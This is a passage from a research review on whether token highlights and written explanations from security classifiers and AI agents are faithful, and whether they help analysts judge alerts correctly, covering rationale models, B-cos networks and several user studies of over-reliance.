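The token selector and the classifier are hard to train together because each token is either kept or dropped, and gradient-based training can't directly optimize an all-or-nothing choice. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, therefore train them separately. They train a first model on the full text and use its attention weights or gradients to rank the tokens. They then train a new classifier on the top-ranked tokens alone. Because this classifier makes the final decision and receives only those tokens, the ranking does not have to be faithful to the first model.

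The selection itself remains unexplained. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a selector that first decides whether a film review is positive, then passes the classifier the review's first word if it is and the first two words if it isn't. The classifier reads only the highlighted words and can label the review by counting them, so the highlight doesn't show what in the review led to the decision.

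Such a highlight would look absurd, but Zheng and colleagues also describe a less obvious version, in which the selector first decides on a label and then picks the three most positive or negative words to match it. In the invented web request, a selector might detect the attack from `sqlmap` but pass on only `../../etc/passwd`. An analyst would then wrongly conclude that the scanner name played no part in the decision. Training the parts separately does not rule this out, because the first model learns to predict the label from the full text before it ranks the tokens.

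*This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises a similar, earlier objection from Jacovi and Goldberg, who suggested classifying the full text first and then finding a selection from it that is enough to produce the same label. Zheng and colleagues reply that this means running the model on text with gaps, where its output may be arbitrary.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable selectors are. They trained two systems on sentences from film reviews and replaced single words with close synonyms, keeping only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selection changed in 33.5% of cases for the more accurate system and 22.6% for the other. Over 70% of the changes in the more accurate system affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who had studied ten examples matched selections to sentences correctly in 45 of 80 cases, which is about as well as guessing.

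These results show that someone who understands the classifier's part of the decision may still be unable to predict what the selector will give it. They do not show that the selectors were passing on hidden labels, because a selector may switch between two equally good words for harmless reasons.

### Making every layer add up

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, avoid a separate selector by changing the layers of the network. They remove the constant terms and make each layer multiply its input by weights that depend on that input. The score for a label then reduces to

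F(*x*) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(*x*) · *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i*. Each term is that token's exact contribution. A further setting, B, weakens a unit's output when its input and weights point in different directions. Higher values concentrate the credit on fewer tokens.

As with surprisal, a token's contribution depends on context, because the weights Wᵢ(*x*) come from the whole text. `passwd` might count heavily because of the tokens around it, and the highlight would not show that.

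Wang and colleagues report that the built-in highlights of B-cos networks scored on average 14.63 points higher for comprehensiveness than the best attribution method on an ordinary BERT encoder. But this compares two different networks, and Edin and colleagues showed that raw scores from different networks are hard to compare. A test within one B-cos network is more convincing. On a hate speech dataset, the built-in highlights scored 59.66 points for comprehensiveness, and gradient times input scored 44.93.

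A transparent network can still learn shortcuts. In the same dataset, 49% of the test comments containing the word "black" had a positive label. The ordinary network gave such comments a positive label 53% of the time. The B-cos network did so 57% of the time at the recommended setting and 74% at a high value of B. The highlights would help someone notice the problem, but the B-cos design made it worse. Wang and colleagues did not test security records.

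### Accuracy and cost

| Design | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X-WAD | F1 of 98.3% and 98.8% after relabelling | No extra runs for the highlight |
| NLLog | F1 of 97.7% on BGL, against 90.8% for LogBERT | 9.9 ms per session, of which the highlight takes 0.2 ms |
| LogSemFuse | Better than the existing detector in 11 of 12 comparisons, equal in one | About 624 language model tokens per new session |
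| MARS | 3.7 to 20.9 points below direct labels from the same model | 0.96 to 1.41 times the estimated cost of direct labels |
| B-cos BERT | About 1 point below ordinary BERT on two datasets, 3 points on a third | Fine-tuning a modified network |

Only the last two rows compare a transparent design with an ordinary version of the same model, so only they indicate how much transparency reduces accuracy. The reduction was much larger for MARS, perhaps because it compresses all the evidence into 11 categories with weights that Choi set by hand.

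Direct labels might also have benefited from shortcuts. A simple classifier that used only the processor type and four basic file properties reached 93.6% balanced accuracy on Windows programs, slightly above the 92.4% average for direct labels. Choi therefore repeated the comparison within four groups of files with the same processor type. Direct labels still did better on average in each group, so processor type alone does not explain their advantage, although other shortcuts might.

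LogSemFuse added less than six seconds to the processing of about 33,000 HDFS test sessions. That is plausible only if the language model's answers had already been stored, so the measured time leaves out the time needed to generate them. A busy system with many new sessions would have to wait for those answers.

NLLog needs people to write rules for new kinds of log. On HDFS, 36 of the 44 templates needed custom wording, and without it the F1 score fell from 99.8% to 69.5%. On BGL, removing the custom wording made almost no difference.

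NLLog's placeholders also limit what it can highlight. In the failed-login entry, a generic marker would replace the address 203.0.113.7. This would prevent the detector from memorising past attackers' addresses, which the model Karlsen and colleagues tested may have done, but it would also prevent the detector from showing that hundreds of failed logins came from the same address.

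## Do highlights help analysts decide better?

Building the highlight into the score makes part of the explanation exact, but it may not help an analyst decide better. Only tests with people can show whether it does, and researchers have measured whether people like an explanation, trust the system more, decide correctly more often, or notice when the model is wrong. People can decide correctly more often without getting better at noticing the model's errors. If a classifier labels 95% of its alerts correctly, an analyst who accepts every label will also be right 95% of the time but will never catch an error.

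### What people liked and trusted

Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyExplainerBot*, built a chatbot that finds anomalies in log files and explains them. The detector is a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder, which reached 99.6% accuracy on 500 test samples from the HDFS file system logs. To pick the important tokens, the software averages the attention that each token *j* receives:

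*s*ⱼ = Σ αᵢⱼ / (L × H × *n*)

where the sum runs over all L layers, all H heads in each layer and all *n* positions *i*. The tokens with the highest averages go into a written report. The report also names the heads and layers whose attention is most concentrated, and warns the user if a special marker, such as the one that opens the input, receives too much of it.

This formula never uses the label, which is a problem beyond the general doubts about attention as an explanation. If someone swapped "normal" and "anomalous" in the output layer, every decision would reverse but the top tokens would stay the same. The markers also remain in the ranking, despite the warning.

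Thirteen people, only one of them a security analyst, tried the chatbot and answered a questionnaire. Ten found it easy to use, and seven said they somewhat trusted its predictions. The chatbot's visual tools displayed attention and attribution scores. Four participants found these tools very useful, while seven either did not use them or did not find them useful. The tools often timed out or displayed stray HTML, so the low ratings may be due more to broken software than to the highlights. Participants liked the suggested actions and the stated reasons best. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured liking and trust but did not ask participants to decide whether an anomaly was real.

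*Can LLMs Explain AI?* (Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian study, also measured preferences. The researchers trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to classify network traffic. They first asked GPT-5 and a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which features had influenced the predictions. The models received descriptions of the features, 50 rows of data and 50 predictions, but no attribution scores. On average, 67% of GPT-5's top three features matched those from SHAP and LIME, compared with 33% for GPT-OSS-20B. One dataset had only six features, so three picked at random would match half of the reference list on average. GPT-5 matched two of the three there and GPT-OSS-20B matched one. Both models overrated `user agent`, a feature that a security expert might well mention but to which SHAP gave almost no importance.

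Because of these errors, Freitas and colleagues did not show the unaided explanations to people. Their 38 participants, only six of whom had advanced knowledge of security, compared SHAP and LIME plots with text that the two language models wrote from the same scores. Twenty-two preferred GPT-5's text, 13 preferred GPT-OSS-20B's and three preferred the plots. The votes were much closer on suitability for technical readers, with 21 for the plots, 19 for GPT-5's text and 23 for GPT-OSS-20B's. The study does not show whether the participants would have noticed that the `user agent` explanation was wrong.

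Experienced analysts can like an explanation without finding it helpful for the main decision. Kaneko, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *PAIEL*, gave seven analysts of industrial networks two written explanations of packets from their own alerts. One came from a language model that saw only the packet, and the other from a system that added passages from the protocol's specification. The specification can prevent misreadings. For one packet, the model without it took `Record Data: 12` to mean 12 bytes of data, when 12 was the value to be written.

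The analysts rated their desire to use the explanations on a five-point scale, giving 2.57 for the unaided model and 4.29 for PAIEL. They also expected PAIEL to save more time. But their rating of how well the explanations helped them tell normal from abnormal traffic fell from 3.43 to 3.29, which is equivalent to one analyst scoring it one point lower. Kaneko and colleagues also report high "faithfulness", which they define as the share of statements that the retrieved documents support. This doesn't measure whether an explanation matches a classifier's decision.

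Bhusal and colleagues interviewed a log expert and a malware expert. The log expert was surprised by the top-ranked event and needed help reading the colours. This expert also wanted a confidence level for each ranking, because without one it was hard to choose a method to rely on. The malware expert looked at lists of top features for a PDF classifier and immediately decided to use only the methods that ranked `pos_image_avg` (a feature about the position of images) first and two related features next.

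That tests plausibility. If the classifier had relied on something else, the expert would have rejected the methods that revealed it. However, the same expert had never considered `author_dot` a sign of malware, was interested to see it in SHAP's list, and asked for examples of files where it had helped. So an expert can respond to an unexpected feature by investigating it or by rejecting the explanation.

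In the eight interviews for *Exploring the use of LLMs to analyse/summarise security logs*, a 2025 thesis, practitioners said they need supporting evidence before they can trust a language model's output. Developers often don't test whether such evidence improves analysts' decisions. *PROVEX* claims in its full title to enhance analysts' trust, but the evidence for its usefulness is feedback from peers and the developers' own analysis of an attack. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a triage experiment with 40 people as future work.

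### Decisions on security alerts

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did measure decisions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts with advice from an AI system, four alerts with each of four displays:

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 |
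| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 |
| "What if" statements | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 |

A typical "what if" statement was that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. These statements took longer to read than the written reasons but led to better decisions, perhaps because they gave people something specific to check. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much.

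None of the displays highlighted tokens. Every condition included an explanation, so the results cannot show that explanations are better than a bare label. Rajhans also gives no separate figures for alerts where the AI's advice was wrong. The trust score is called "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A higher score means people trusted the system more, whether or not that trust was warranted.

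Microsoft ran a larger experiment that deliberately included wrong advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 security analysts to classify 25 emails each as malicious or harmless. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a text file with its reasons. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order as the second group, starting with those the agent had flagged, but did not know that an AI was involved.

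The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. For example, he changed the verdict on a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 to "not malicious" and took the reasons from a genuine Microsoft 365 email, making sure no detail obviously conflicted with the malicious one. Each queue contained one wrong verdict of each kind.

| Agent's verdict | Correct decisions without the agent | Correct decisions with the agent |
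|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 52% | 46% |
| "Not malicious", right | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 83% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, 2.7 times the control group's rate of 17%. A Russian trade article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), opens by claiming that analysts who got a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as those without advice. This figure is probably rounded from Bono's result, which concerns phishing emails, not logs.

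The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the written reasons may not have caused it. The verdict was on the main screen, while the reasons were in a separate file, and Bono does not report how many people opened it. The order of the emails could also have contributed, because analysts with the agent saw the email it had wrongly cleared after all the flagged ones and may have stopped expecting attacks by then. The group that had the same order but no verdicts could help separate these effects, but Bono leaves it out of this comparison.

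The analysts had reason to accept the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them that 95% of these verdicts were correct, and in each queue 19 out of 20 were. A correct decision earned one point for a harmless email and four for a malicious one, so accepting a "not malicious" verdict without reading the email earned 0.95 points on average, and rejecting it earned 0.20. Pay also depended on speed. Over a whole queue, the verdicts on harmless emails prevented about four false alarms per analyst, while the verdict on the wrongly cleared email led to 0.29 extra missed attacks per analyst. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed attack does.

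Analysts were more careful with "malicious" verdicts. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, they were not significantly more likely to agree than the control group was to make the same mistake unaided. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it, and Microsoft's product already closes such emails automatically. But the analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, and automatic closing would miss all of them.

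### Judging right and wrong answers

The experiment closest to self-reported highlights used maths and reading questions. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (*HoT*, 2025) prompted language models to repeat a question with tags around the key facts, then write an answer with matching tags wherever it used those facts. Software turned the tags into colours. The researchers chose 60 right and 60 wrong answers and made a second copy of each without the colours. Sixty-three students judged ten answers each, with two minutes per question. Since the groups with and without colours read the same reasoning, any difference between their judgements should come from the highlights.

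In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) varied the explanation instead. They gave high school graduates difficult science and maths problems with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Each group had 25 people. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, much like a junior analyst facing an unfamiliar attack.

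| Experiment | What people saw | Correct judgements, AI right | Correct judgements, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Reasoning without highlights | 79% | 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same reasoning with highlights | 84% | 55% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 42% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 53% |

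Highlights cut the time that students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment took per answer from 62 seconds to 47. They also made the students 17 points worse at recognising wrong answers and nearly six points better at recognising right ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, the loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain could be. One possible reason for the loss is that the coloured facts were in the question, which made an answer look well supported even when the reasoning from those facts was faulty. Span validity could have the same effect on a log analyst, who finds the highlighted string in the record and takes that as confirmation of the label.

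Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still help overall, because models are usually right. By their own figures, the gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Security alerts would often be less accurate than that. Analysts read the alerts, and because attacks are so rare, a detector can label 99% of all records correctly and still be wrong about most of its alerts.

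In the study by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only about five, and the rise for wrong answers is well within the range of chance for groups of this size. These results are less bleak than the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct. Among the answers people accepted, the share that were wrong was highest for those who saw no explanation. Giving arguments on both sides looks more promising, because it was the only type of explanation in the table that improved judgements of both right and wrong answers. For an alert, the equivalent would be a display that also marks signs of harmless activity.

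Other experiments support the concern about over-reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was correct.

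### Plausible highlights and odd ones

None of these experiments showed highlighted log tokens to people, and none compared faithful highlights with unfaithful ones. The effect of faithfulness on analysts' decisions therefore still has to be inferred from related evidence.

A highlight can expose a wrong label only if it tends to look different when the label is wrong. The odd `session` highlight exposed a wrong label to MOLOT's developers. If they had instead asked a language model to justify the "benign" label, it might have cited ordinary installation steps that were actually in the package. A reviewer who checked those steps would have found nothing wrong and approved the package, without learning that the file name had affected the label.

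In an invented example, a classifier gets 80 of 100 labels right. An analyst sees either a self-reported highlight, which nearly always looks sensible, or an attribution highlight, which often looks odd when the classifier has used a shortcut.

| Type of highlight | Looks odd, label right | Looks odd, label wrong | Share of labels that are right when the highlight looks sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
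| Self-reported | 4 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 81% |
| Attribution | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 89% |

An analyst who rechecks every odd-looking case would find two of the 20 errors with the self-reported highlights, while making four unnecessary checks, and 12 with the attribution highlights, while making 16. When a self-report looks sensible, the label is right about 81% of the time, compared with 80% for all labels, so it should barely change the analyst's confidence. Over-reliance occurs when it raises that confidence by much more.

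Some evidence suggests that people do give unfaithful explanations too much credit. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones. The best evidence that odd highlights could help comes from Kim and colleagues, whose participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But an analyst needs to know the log format to see that a highlighted token is odd, whereas anyone can notice that two sentences contradict each other. If correct alerts often come with odd highlights, analysts may also start to ignore those highlights, or discard the method as the malware expert would have done.

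Odd highlights have helped researchers find faults in data and models, such as the mislabelled requests in X-WAD. Those researchers had time to investigate a pattern across many records, but an analyst with a queue of alerts usually doesn't. More faithful highlights also wouldn't reveal every kind of error. In the false alarm about the nightly backups, for example, even a faithful highlight would have looked sensible.

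A direct experiment would give analysts the same log entries and labels, and randomly assign them to see no highlight, a self-reported highlight, an attribution highlight or a highlight on random tokens of the same length. Researchers would first use removal tests to measure how faithful each highlight was. They would need to include both false alarms and missed attacks, and report results for wrong and correct labels separately. To detect a fall as large as the one in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, from 72% to 55%, they would need roughly 120 decisions on wrong labels for each display, or 30 analysts judging four wrong labels each. Smaller effects, or analysts who differ widely in skill, would require more decisions.
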